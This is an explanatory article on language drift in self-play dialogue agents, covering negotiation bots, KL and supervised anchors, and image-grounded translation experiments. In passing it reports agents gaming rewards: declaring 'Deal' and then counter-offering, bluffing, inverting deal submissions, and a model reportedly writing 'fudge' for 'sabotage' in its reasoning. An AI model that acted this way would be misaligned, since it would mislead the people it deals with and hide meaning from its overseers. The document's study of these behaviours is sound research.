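# Keeping word meanings human in self-play dialogue agents: grounding tasks, supervised updates and multitask training

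## How agents that start with human language change its meaning

A dialogue agent is a program that holds a conversation to complete a task, such as booking a table, dividing up goods or telling a partner which of two pictures to pick. Most learn to talk from text that people wrote. When they then practise with other programs and are rewarded for finishing the task, their language tends to move away from human language. Researchers call this language drift. Sometimes it is obvious because the sentences become garbled. It is harder to notice when the agent still writes good English but a few words have changed meaning.

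In *Deal or No Deal?*, an early report on bargaining agents, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) found that updating both partners led them away from human language. Those networks were small, but the problem has persisted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists debate, negotiation and attack-and-defence exercises among the tasks that large language models now practise against each other. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) treats private codes as the central difficulty when such models talk among themselves, and cites a report that OpenAI's o3 consistently used "fudge" for "sabotage" in its written reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, extend the term "language drift" to the reasoning text of a single model with no partner, and point out that a reward for the final answer puts no pressure on the wording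 that leads up to it.

### Imitation first, reward second

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard training pipeline with two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict each next word in human dialogues, captions or translations. This gives it grammar and a vocabulary with roughly the usual meanings, but doesn't make it good at the task. An agent trained this way to book restaurants may recommend generic places, because training on next-word prediction doesn't measure whether bookings succeed.

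The second stage provides that check. The agent attempts the task and receives a score, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Its partner is usually another model. A person would be ideal, but the method needs far more conversations than people can supply, and experiments with people are hard to repeat exactly. In self-play, agents talk to copies of themselves or to other trained agents and learn from the task's reward. In the simplest version, a speaker sends a message and a listener acts on it. The listener can be joint, meaning it learns alongside the speaker, or fixed, meaning it learned its language beforehand and no longer changes.

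A two-word example, based on a signalling game analysed in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021), shows why the difference matters. The speaker sees a triangle or a square. The listener should push a red button for a triangle and a blue one for a square, but can't see the shape and has only the speaker's word, "red" or "blue", to go on. Both agents get one point if the listener pushes the right button and nothing otherwise.

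With English usage, a triangle leads the speaker to say "red", the listener pushes the red button, and both score. Now suppose that both agents have swapped the words. The triangle leads to "blue", the listener responds to "blue" by pushing red, and both score again. The reward depends on the shape and the button. The word in between doesn't enter into it. If *s* is the probability that the speaker picks the English word and *l* the probability that the listener takes a word in its English sense, the expected reward is

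$$s\,l + (1-s)(1-l)$$

This equals 1 when both agents speak English and 1 when both have swapped. If only one of them swaps, it is 0. So the reward punishes a misunderstanding between the partners, and a misunderstanding that they share costs them nothing. A fixed listener who knows English has *l* = 1, the expression shrinks to *s*, and English becomes the only way to full marks. (In a richer game the speaker might still find odd strings of words that happen to set off the right action in that particular listener.)

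Agents can drift away from English even when it scores as well as the alternative, partly because they rarely start with perfect English. Two agents that have just been trained by imitation still make mistakes, and the one further from English can pull the other away from it. In larger tasks, human usage may also not be the highest-scoring code for two networks, which can gain from repeating a useful word or dropping small ones. Once the agents have drifted, nothing in the reward brings them back.

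### Three formulas

Self-play needs a rule that turns a score into a change in the model. Many of the experiments use a policy gradient, of which REINFORCE is the basic version. In the notation of Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, slightly simplified, the change to the parameters θ is

$$\Delta\theta \propto (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid o)$$

Here *o* is what the speaker observes, *m* is the message it sent, and π is the probability the model gave that message. *R* is the reward and *b* is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes the message more probable. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the reward is above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is below. The formula has no term for a word's ordinary meaning. If the speaker tries "blue" on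 a triangle and the listener happens to push red, the update makes "blue" more likely for the next triangle.

Some experiments replace this trial-and-error rule with the Gumbel-softmax straight-through estimator, which sends the listener's error back to the speaker through a smooth approximation of the word choice. Learning is steadier, but the agents are still trained only for task success, so Lu and colleagues expect drift with this method too.

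Imitation uses cross-entropy. For a human-written sentence with words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, in a context *c* such as an image or the dialogue so far, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i}, c)$$

The less probable the model finds a human's word, the higher its loss on that word. The loss is 0.69 for a word to which it gave probability 0.5, and 0.11 for one to which it gave 0.9. A supervised update is a training step that lowers this loss, and so makes human-written text more probable under the model. Whether it protects the meaning of "red" depends on the text. Examples in which people say "red" on seeing a triangle bear directly on the swap. Lecture transcripts would preserve the agent's English in general but might not keep the meaning of "red" from changing.

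The third device, the KL penalty, needs no further human text. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model as a reference and subtracts a cost from the reward:

$$R - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(m \mid o) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m \mid o)\big]$$

The average of the bracket over the messages that the tuned model sends is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the reference gave a message probability 0.001 and the tuned model gives it 0.1, the bracket is about 4.6, and β scales the resulting penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used such a penalty to keep a tuned model from moving too far from its starting point. Lambert notes that researchers had applied the idea to dialogue agents well before large language models became popular, and that many who now train reasoning models turn the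 penalty off.

How well the penalty preserves meaning depends on the reference model's input. If the model also receives the shape, it gives "blue" a low probability for a triangle, so the penalty for the swap is large. If it scores only whether a message is likely English, "blue" is about as probable as "red", and the penalty is no larger for the swapped code than for the original. The penalty also applies only to the speaker's choice of words, so it doesn't stop a jointly trained listener from interpreting the same words differently.

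### Three kinds of drift

The distinctions that follow come, with small changes, from Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. A message such as "Push push red button red the" is ungrammatical, but "red" still means red, and a patient human would probably push the right button.

In machine learning, semantic drift means that an agent's messages no longer agree with their natural-language meaning. For example, an agent has drifted if it writes "Please push the blue button" to get the red one pushed, even though the sentence is grammatical. Historical linguists use the same term for ordinary changes in human languages, as when a specific word becomes general. Jacob and colleagues distinguish this older sense from the machine learning one.

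Pragmatic drift is harder to see. Suppose a speaker says "Push the red button" when there are two red buttons, one larger than the other. The sentence is fluent and fits either button, so a human listener would have to guess. The trained listener pushes the larger one every time, because the pair has settled on that reading over thousands of rounds. Such understandings do no harm among friends, but a dialogue agent is meant to eventually talk to someone who was not there when the understanding formed. Lu and colleagues call their third category functional drift and define it somewhat differently. Their example is an agent that agrees to a deal and then carries out a different trade.

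A message can be bad in all three ways at once, but the distinction matters because a method that repairs the grammar may not correct the meanings.

### What each measure can detect

BLEU scores, from 0 to 100, the overlap in short word sequences between a message and a human-written reference. It needs a reference for every message. Translation data supply these, which is one reason why Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, chose a translation game to study drift. A falling score shows that the language has changed, but not how. If the reference is "a man in a red coat pushes a bicycle", an agent that has swapped its colours writes "a man in a blue coat pushes a bicycle" and keeps eight of the nine words. A faithful paraphrase, "someone wheels his bike along in a scarlet jacket", keeps two. Over a whole test set BLEU does respond to lost content,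 but it mainly measures surface form, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and the score can stay fairly high when a handful of words have changed meaning.

A second measure is the probability that a separate text-only language model assigns to the message. Lazaridou and colleagues use it to detect structural drift, and it works for this because jumbled words get a very low probability. It is nearly useless for detecting the colour swap, because "push the blue button" is as ordinary a sentence as "push the red button". It can also overrate an agent that has fallen back on stock phrases, since common sentences score better than exact but unusual ones.

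Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, also run the comparison in the other direction, measuring how probable human translations are under the tuned agent. This measure takes the source sentence into account, so an agent that now prefers "blue" where people write "red" scores worse. But an agent can score badly on such a test without any decline in its language. Lewis and colleagues warn that in a negotiation, distance from human utterances may reflect a different strategy about what to say.

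To measure semantic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues compute the probability of a message given the image, using a model trained on human captions. If the picture shows a red coat, "blue coat" should get a low probability. Lu and colleagues use a related test in which a pretrained model has to pick the right image out of twenty based on the message. Both tests depend on the accuracy of their models, so they won't detect an agent that confuses coats with jackets if the model can't reliably distinguish the two. Broken grammar also lowers the probability score, so a drop doesn't prove that meanings have changed. The score also ignores the other images that the listener had to choose from. "Push the red button" accurately describes a scene with two red buttons, so the score doesn't detect a pragmatic pact between agents about which button it refers to.

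If a speaker does well with the listener it trained with but badly with one that learned separately, this suggests that some of its success rested on a private understanding. The test is too easy if the new listener has the same training data and the same kind of network, because it may share the speaker's habits. Failure is also ambiguous, since the new listener may simply be a poor one. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, found uneven results when they mixed partners, even among agents that had all learned from human examples. Many different policies can fit a finite set of such examples and still earn a high reward. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* proposes a more direct check, in which agents judge the same events and keep only the terms on which they agree closely enough. This establishes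 that the agents share a meaning, but not that humans share it, since two agents that had both swapped "red" and "blue" would pass.

The remaining measure, success with human listeners, is the closest to what anyone wants to know. Lazaridou and colleagues treat the gap between a speaker's success with its own joint listener and its success with people as a rough sign of pragmatic drift. Semantic drift also widens this gap, so it points to a private convention between the agents only where the messages are already fluent and true. The gap could also arise because the trained listener is better than a person at some visual detail that the words accurately describe. People can often recover the sense of a garbled sentence, and over repeated rounds they may learn an agent's quirks, so good human scores don't guarantee that the language stayed ordinary. Human trials also cost money, and experimenters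 run them on far fewer messages than the automatic measures.

### Anchors, and two meanings of "multitask"

An anchor is any part of the training meant to keep the agents' language close to human usage. The KL penalty is one anchor, and image grounding is another. In image grounding, a model trained on human captions to match words with pictures scores the speaker's messages against the image, and the score becomes part of the reward. In the button game, this model would be shown the button to be pushed, so "blue" for a red button would lose points even when the listener responds correctly. A third anchor is supervised updates on human text, mixed in with the self-play updates, which pull the speaker toward the words that people chose. Lowe and colleagues call any method that combines the two kinds of update supervised self-play, or S2P, whatever their order or proportion.

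The remaining anchor is multitask training, and here the literature uses one word for two quite different things. In Lazaridou and colleagues the two tasks are playing the game and imitating human captions. The speaker minimises a weighted sum,

$$\lambda_f L_{\mathrm{reward}} + \lambda_s L_{\mathrm{imitation}}$$

where a larger λ_s gives the human captions more say. This is a supervised multitask objective, and it belongs to the S2P family. There is still only one game.

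In Jacob and colleagues' multitask training, agents play several games. Each game has its own rewards and its own speaker, called an instructor, and all the instructors share a single listener, the executor. This multi-instructor training needs no human text during self-play. The executor's knowledge of human usage comes from pretraining, and the hope is that it can't change a word's meaning to suit one instructor without failing another. The reward still doesn't favor English, because all the instructors and the executor could swap the meanings of "red" and "blue" together without losing any reward. If this method does keep word meanings human, it must be because agents that start near human usage are less likely to reach the swapped code, whereas a supervised objective penalizes the swapped code itself.

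## Negotiation agents that return to human dialogues after every four reward updates

The best-known case of language drift comes from a bargaining game. Lewis and colleagues, at Facebook's AI laboratory and Georgia Tech, chose bargaining because a negotiator has to both decide what to ask for and put it into words, and the final score makes success easy to measure. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and have to divide it. Each has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole pool and are set so that the players can't both score 10. They chat in free text until one declares a deal, and then each separately enters who gets what. Both score zero if their entries conflict or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

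Those separate entries work like the buttons in the two-button game. If only one agent has started saying "hat" for the ball, the entries conflict and neither agent gets a reward, but if both have, they get the usual reward for the deal.

For human examples, the researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play each other, and collected 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios. The workers averaged 6.6 turns per dialogue and 7.6 words per turn. About 80% of the dialogues ended in a deal, and players scored 6.0 points on average.

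The imitation model is a recurrent neural network that takes the item counts and one player's values as input and learns to predict the dialogue word by word. A second component takes the finished dialogue and predicts the division that the humans entered. The training data therefore connect words to both values and outcomes, so a model that had swapped "hat" and "ball" would predict both the dialogue and the division poorly. The trained agent wrote fluently but gave in too easily.

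### The reward and the two anchors

Self-play was supposed to make it bargain harder. After each simulated conversation, every word that the learning agent wrote gets credit according to the final score. Slightly simplified, the credit for the word at position *t* in a dialogue of length *T* is

$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu)$$

where *r* is the agent's score, μ is the running average of past scores and γ is 0.95. If the agent scores 8 when the average is 6, the last word gets a credit of 2 and a word twenty places earlier gets about 0.7. REINFORCE then makes words with positive credit more probable. Nothing in the credit separates a good demand from the way the agent happened to phrase it. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, identify this as a cause of the damage to language: the same parameters control strategy and wording,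 so an update meant for one also changes the other.

Lewis and colleagues guarded against language drift in two ways. First, the learning agent practised against a frozen copy of the imitation model, because they had seen drift when both agents learned. Like the fixed listener in the button game, this partner keeps to roughly human usage.

Lewis and colleagues also anchored the agent by making one supervised update on a batch of 16 examples from the human dialogues after every four reward updates. This anchor was stronger than it might seem from the ratio, because the learning rate was 0.5 for the supervised updates and 0.1 for the reward updates. The gradient was capped at 1 for both, so, leaving momentum aside, one supervised update could move the parameters by up to 0.5, and four reward updates by up to 0.4 in total. Training ran for 4,086 simulated conversations. With one reward update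 per conversation, that comes to roughly a thousand supervised updates. Lewis and colleagues didn't compare other ratios, but Lowe and colleagues later compared schedules systematically in a different game.

### What happened to the language and the scores

The researchers measured the language by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain about a human's next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. Perplexity on test dialogues was 5.47 for the imitation model and 5.86 after self-play, a rise of 7%. Some of this small increase may come from the agent's tougher bargaining. The models also ranked 2,083 human messages by how well they fitted a given point in a dialogue. The average rank of the message the person had actually sent was almost unchanged, at 522nd before self-play and 518th after it.

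Neither figure measures whether the agent still uses "hat" to mean a hat. Games with people are a better check, since a person who misunderstands the agent will enter the wrong deal.

| Agent | Score against imitation model | Score with people | Deals reached with people | Score in those deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Self-play | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
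| Self-play with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Self-play raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the model it had practised with but lowered it by 0.4 with people. The drop with people came entirely from failed negotiations. When they did reach a deal, the self-play agent earned slightly more than the imitation agent had. For self-play alone, Lewis and colleagues' claim that agents trained by reward beat their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans is true only if failed negotiations are left out.

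The agents' stubbornness is a simpler explanation than private language for this gap between the trained partner and humans. The agents trained or steered by reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The imitation model eventually gave in, while people understood the demand but often preferred zero points to accepting it. The agreement figures can't rule out some misunderstanding as well, because they don't separate people who walked away from people who entered a conflicting deal.

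The table's last two rows add planning by rollouts, which changes no parameters. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten candidate messages, simulates five continuations for each, and sends the one with the highest expected score. Rollouts can therefore affect language only by selecting among sentences the model could already produce. The only agent with a higher average score with people than plain imitation, 5.2 against 4.7, used rollouts and had no self-play training.

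### When "Deal" comes before a counter-offer

Lewis and colleagues noticed that the agent that combined self-play and rollouts would begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then propose something different, which frustrated human partners. Yarats and Lewis give an example from later work on the same game, in which one side offers two hats and the other replies, "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats".

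The researchers' explanation for why the agents start counter-offers with "Deal" depends on the word keeping its usual associations, even though this use looks like semantic drift to an English speaker, who would say "deal" to accept an offer. In the human dialogues, messages that begin with "I agree" mostly come at the end, and the other player seldom reopens the bargaining. A model trained on those dialogues predicts that any offer that follows such an opening will be accepted, so a counter-offer that starts with "Deal" gets a high expected score during a rollout. If the agents had redefined "deal" as "here is my next offer", the partner would treat it as an offer and the tactic would stop working.

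Yarats and Lewis also found the behavior only in models that used rollouts. This is evidence against a convention built up in training, because rollouts only choose among messages the model already generates. The behavior is better described as strategy, or perhaps as exploitation of a partner that has learned where "deal" occurs but not that it commits the speaker to anything. The practical harm is much the same either way, since a person still can't rely on the agent's "deal" to mean agreement. The behavior is close to what Lu and colleagues call functional drift, except that this agent openly states the different trade in the same message.

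The agents' bluffing is also a matter of strategy. Lewis and colleagues found cases where an agent asked for items worth nothing to it so that it could later "compromise" by giving them up. This kind of bluff only works if the partner takes "I want the books" in the ordinary sense.

### The "own language" story of 2017

By then some of the agents were already well known for a conversation between two Facebook bots that The Atlantic printed in June 2017. *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduced it. Bob writes "i can i i everything else", Alice answers that "balls have zero to me to me to me", with many more repetitions, and they go on like that for a dozen turns. By the end of July, the bots were being presented as dangerous. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) collected some of the coverage, including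 a question in the Sun about whether machines were taking over and an Australian channel's reference to an "artificial intelligence emergency".

The researchers' account was less dramatic. Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that in some early experiments the team had rewarded the agents only for reaching their goal. After thousands of conversations the agents "started using words in ways that people wouldn't". The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped those runs, added known techniques for keeping the English correct, and continued the project. Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity" and irresponsible, according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017). Facebook had already disclosed in its June announcement that agents developed their own language when both were updated, and gave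 this as the reason for freezing one of them.

Even the corrections weren't entirely accurate. The Register wrote that the team had fixed a software bug, whereas Lewis described a reward that left English out. It is also unclear how much of a language the agents were using. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) translates one of Bob's lines as a request for three items, with the rest going to Alice. Batra had told a reporter in 2017 that an agent might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. That code is plausible, but he offered it as an illustration. Testing it would require changing the number of repetitions and seeing whether the partner's entry changed too, and none of these accounts mentions such a test. A Facebook spokesperson did tell The Atlantic that conversations like this one sometimes ended in successful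 deals, so the garbled text may well have carried some information. The transcript clearly shows structural drift, but nobody can tell from reading it whether "balls" had also changed its meaning.

### Which anchor did the work?

If, as Lewis told Snopes, the drifting agents were rewarded only for achieving the goal, those runs had no supervised updates. According to the paper, drift occurred when both partners were learning. It seems likely, then, that the failed runs had neither supervised updates nor a frozen partner, and that the successful run had both. Lewis and colleagues give no perplexity for the failed runs, and they don't report results for a frozen partner without supervised updates or a learning partner with them. The study shows that the two methods together were enough to keep the agents' English usable in this game, but it can't show how much the human dialogues contributed.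 It's possible that the frozen partner alone would have prevented most of the drift.

To test the effect on fluency, Yarats and Lewis later trained agents on the same game with and without the interleaved supervised updates and plotted reward against perplexity. They concluded that applying the reward to all of the parameters led to high scores but poor language. The supervised updates did not remove this conflict between reward and fluency.

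*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) kept the four-to-one schedule and a partner trained only by imitation, but got a much worse result than the 2017 study. Perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23, and the number of different messages the agent used across 200 test scenarios fell from 109 to 5. The agent had learned that the simulated partner would eventually yield if it kept insisting on the hat and the ball. In one sample dialogue, it writes "I need the hat and ball" three times in a row and gets both. Each of those sentences is grammatical and keeps its ordinary meaning. The schedule and the imitation-trained partner therefore did not prevent a collapse in variety, and the large rise in perplexity is weak evidence about word meaning in this case.

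Zhao and colleagues did remove the supervised updates entirely in a second task. The agent supplied replies in recorded conversations about things like train bookings, so it had no learning partner to form a code with. Trained on reward alone, it raised its success rate from 61% to 79%, but BLEU dropped from 18.9 to 1.4. Its replies had become strings of train numbers and days, which were enough to score well on the task. With one supervised update for every hundred reward updates, perplexity and BLEU improved again, but the reward rose less. This is good evidence that even occasional human examples help to preserve grammar when nothing else does, though it doesn't show how they affect the meaning of a word like "hat" in a bargaining game.

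All three follow-up projects on this game recommended instead that reward updates not change the agent's wording. Yarats and Lewis's agent first picks a short plan for its message and then writes it out, and reward updates change only the choice of plan. It repeated a message in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for the agent trained on the older schedule. Zhao and colleagues used a similar split, and their agent's perplexity rose only from 5.35 to 6.14 while its stock of messages grew from 58 to 202. The agent in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) learns to choose among fewer than ten types of move, such as proposing or agreeing, and then fills in a sentence retrieved from human dialogues. Hand-written rules interpret the partner's replies, so two such agents would have no way to agree on a new meaning for "hat". However, the agent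 can only learn to make moves that the designers have listed.

### The same game with large language models

Researchers still use the game. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on it and five other tasks, and the model matched much larger GPT models. The paper's main results are about how much the agent wins and which tactics it uses. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) looked more closely at language. Its setup removes both of the 2017 anchors, since in the main runs the model never sees a human example of the game and neither player stays frozen. Two copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games, and the researchers finetune the model on the dialogues that scored above average. They repeat this with the new model for up to ten rounds.

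The model's average score against itself rose from 0.4 to 5.8, and its score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. The share of games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. People could evidently understand the model, although the 2017 experience suggested that its language would turn into gibberish. Most of the improvement came from following the rules and finishing games, and among completed games with people the scores didn't improve over the rounds. The untrained model was so poor at the task that it could improve a lot without inventing a new code.

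Liao and colleagues found that in the original version of the game, dialogues became shorter and the vocabulary shrank. In a cooperative version, where both players receive the sum of the two scores, dialogues became longer and the vocabulary held steady or grew. For their closest measure of meaning, they had GPT-4 mark messages in which a player misstated its own values, proposed an impossible division, or entered a deal that contradicted the conversation. The share of such messages fell from 27% to 6% in the original game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-4's judgments by hand and agreed with 92. Since GPT-4 reads the messages as ordinary English, a pair of agents that had swapped "hat" and "ball" should have produced more contradictions. The test doesn't distinguish drift from lies or careless errors, but a fall of this size makes widespread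 semantic drift unlikely.

Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for drift to appear, or that stronger language models resist it better. Their training rule also differs from the one used in 2017. It trains the model to imitate whole successful dialogues, most of which were already in normal English. More rounds might have done harm in the cooperative game, where scores with people peaked at 11.6 and began to decline before the tenth round. At the end, the model reached a deal in 91% of games with itself but only 64% with people. The researchers attribute part of that gap to people not reading the model's very long messages.

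In a third version of the game, the model reversed the meaning of its final submission. Each player's reward in this version is its own score minus the other's. Each player ends the game by submitting the items it wants for itself, and the program checks whether the two lists add up to the pool. Suppose the pool is three books, two hats and a ball, and the players have agreed that one gets a book and both hats. That player should submit one book and two hats, and the other should submit two books and the ball. The model learned to submit the *other* player's share. When both copies do this, the lists still add up, so the program accepts the deal. The strategy failed against GPT-4, and in preliminary trials with people about 95% of games ended without agreement.

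This is the same kind of swapped code as in the button game, but here the model writes fluent English. The meaning of a formal entry changed, while the words of the conversation may have kept their meanings. Liao and colleagues attribute the reversal to how few games under this reward ended in a valid deal. The few kept for finetuning included some that had succeeded through inverted entries, so each round of training made the inversion more common.

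## A translation game in which images check the meaning of the English

A change in an agent's wording may simply reflect a new strategy in a negotiation, but this is much less likely in translation. Lee and colleagues designed a game in which the speaker reads a French sentence and writes an English one. The listener reads only the English and writes a German sentence, which alone determines the reward.

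The researchers had human-written English and German versions of every French sentence. They train the agents on the French and German, and use the human English only for evaluation. BLEU on the German output measures success at the task, while BLEU on the English message measures how closely its wording matches the human version. If the German score rises while the English score falls, the agents are conveying the content in messages that are less like human English.

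### The rules of the game

Both agents are small recurrent networks. They first learned to translate from a collection of TED talks, then played the game on photo captions, a kind of text that was new to them. The captions come from *Multi30K*, a dataset that Elliott, Frank and colleagues (2016) built by hiring professional translators to translate one English caption for each of 31,014 photographs into German. French translations were added later. The dataset's repository lists 29,000 captions per language for training and 1,014 for validation.

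The listener learns jointly with the speaker, using cross-entropy to make the human German sentence more probable given whatever English message it receives. The speaker learns by REINFORCE, and its reward is the log-probability that the listener gives to the human German sentence. A speaker that swaps two English words therefore loses reward only until the listener learns the swapped meanings.

The researchers noticed early on that the speaker's messages became very long. Training gave it no particular incentive to end a sentence, so it kept repeating the same word. In all the self-play runs, they capped each English message at the length of its French source, because overlong messages lower BLEU and would have hidden any other change. The cap is a crude anchor, although Lee and colleagues don't count it as one.

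### Two additions to the reward

The two anchors that they do test are extra terms in the speaker's reward. With both in use, it is

$$R = \log p_{\mathrm{listener}}(\text{German}\mid m) + \beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(m) + \beta_G \log p_{G}(\text{image}\mid m)$$

where *m* is the English message and the two β's set the weight of each anchor.

The second term comes from a language model trained on English text before the game and kept fixed during it. Lee and colleagues trained one model on WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, one each on the captions of two photo collections, MS COCO and Flickr30k, and a fourth on all three. This term rewards messages that look like English, whatever they are about. In the paper's example, the speaker has to convey two elephants and a lion, but a fluent sentence about democracy would still score well. Scoring each word instead of the whole sentence gave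 worse results, and the researchers suspect that the speaker learned to maximize this frequent reward at the expense of the translation.

The third term uses the photograph that belongs to each caption. Neither agent sees it. A separate image-caption ranker looks at the photo and the English message and scores how well they match. The ranker is a VSE++ model, a design by Faghri, Fleet and colleagues (2017), in *VSE++*. One network turns the image into a list of numbers and another does the same for the sentence, and the similarity *s* is high when the two lists point in the same direction. The training data are photos with captions that people wrote. For a photo *i* and its caption *c*, the loss is

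$$\max_{c'}\big[\alpha + s(i,c') - s(i,c)\big]_+ + \max_{i'}\big[\alpha + s(i',c) - s(i,c)\big]_+$$

Here *c*′ and *i*′ are wrong captions and wrong photos from the same training batch, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Each part of the loss uses only the highest-scoring wrong answer. If the true pair scores 0.6, the highest-scoring wrong caption scores 0.5 and the required margin α is 0.2, the first part of the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the true pair scores at least 0.2 higher than that caption.

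Lee and colleagues trained their ranker on Flickr30k, which has five human captions per photo. In the closest setup that Faghri and colleagues tested, the model was given a human caption and ranked the matching photo first among 1,000 in 32.3% of cases and in the top ten in 72.1%. That is accurate enough to reward a speaker for mentioning the right things, but the ranker will miss many details. The combined reward uses the language model to preserve grammar and the ranker to preserve word choice.

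### English and German scores

Lee and colleagues trained each self-play version three times. The table gives the mean BLEU scores and standard deviations over the three runs. Training with reward alone lowered the English BLEU score by 14.80 points, and the last column gives the share of this loss that each anchor prevented.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | English loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
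| Pretrained, no self-play | 27.18 | 16.30 | |
| Speaker frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 | |
| Reward only | 12.38 ± 0.67 | 24.51 ± 1.48 | 0% |
| Images only | 14.20 ± 1.58 | 26.23 ± 1.08 | 12% |
| WikiText language model | 21.63 ± 1.25 | 26.88 ± 0.12 | 63% |
| WikiText language model and images | 23.65 ± 1.91 | 27.87 ± 0.15 | 76% |
| COCO language model | 25.05 ± 1.40 | 27.66 ± 0.34 | 86% |
| COCO language model and images | 26.24 ± 0.28 | 27.86 ± 0.24 | 94% |
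| Flickr30k language model | 24.85 ± 1.14 | 27.60 ± 0.27 | 84% |
| Flickr30k language model and images | 25.99 ± 1.62 | 27.82 ± 0.41 | 92% |
| Language model on all three | 23.60 ± 1.05 | 27.67 ± 0.39 | 76% |
| Language model on all three and images | 24.75 ± 0.40 | 28.08 ± 0.73 | 84% |

The second row shows how little the drift improved the German. When the speaker is fixed and only the listener learns, German BLEU rises by 6.07 points and the English doesn't change. Letting the speaker learn from reward alone adds another 2.14 points of German BLEU but cuts the English score by more than half.

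The anchored pairs also translate better than the pair that was free to invent any code, so drift wasn't necessary for success in this game. Lee and colleagues suggest that the anchors narrow the search to a smaller set of possible languages. That seems right to me for trial-and-error learning in general, since a speaker choosing from some 20,000 words at each position can easily settle on a poor code.

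 Their upper bound, a model of the same size trained to translate French directly into German, scored 30.73.

The last column needs some caution because the speaker can score above its pretrained level. It learned its English from lectures, and it can move closer to the human captions just by picking up their style through the language model trained on captions. Some of the "avoided loss" in the lower half of the table may therefore be new learning that offsets drift elsewhere.

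### When a child became a "punk"

One of the models without anchors showed clear semantic drift. For a French sentence about a child sitting on a rock, the speaker wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener correctly produced "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen" (a child sits on a rock). The model wrote "punk" for 15 of the 35 validation captions where the human English has "child". Lee and colleagues found that none of the training data used "punk" to mean a child, so the agents must have picked up this usage during self-play.

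The swap from the button game appears here in a real vocabulary, though the rest of the code was less reliable. Another caption described a toddler eating a snack at a table. The speaker again wrote "punk", with "airline" near the end of the message, and the German translation described a child reading a book at a table.

The researchers saw such swaps less often with the language model and never with both anchors. A ranker could plausibly prevent the "punk" swap, since the word should be a poor match for a photo of a toddler. But the researchers report a count for only one word in one model and no systematic search for swapped words, so rarer swaps in the anchored models could have gone unnoticed.

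### Which words came back

A broader measure is how often the speaker uses a word that appears in the human English. Lee and colleagues computed this separately for different types of word.

| Words in the human English | Reward only | With language model | With language model and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Full stops | 36% | 84% | 88% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
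| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% | 29% |

The language model restored full stops and small grammatical words, but it barely improved nouns and verbs and made adjectives worse. Its large gain in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that it preserved meaning, because BLEU gives a matching "a" or full stop the same credit as a matching "child". When the researchers added images, scores rose by 4 points for nouns, 8 for verbs and 12 for adjectives, which is the study's best evidence that the images helped words keep their meaning.

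The effect is also much smaller than the BLEU scores suggest. The two anchors together raised recall by 5 points for nouns, 9 for verbs and 1 for adjectives, compared with reward alone. For adjectives, the images only made up for the recall lost by adding the language model.

One caption shows how that drawback arises. The human version describes an old man in a black jacket. With reward alone, the speaker wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", with "table" repeated several more times. The listener still recovered a man in black, but with a shirt instead of a jacket. With the language model, the English was far more readable, but both the English and the German lost "black". The speaker with both anchors kept the man, the jacket and its color.

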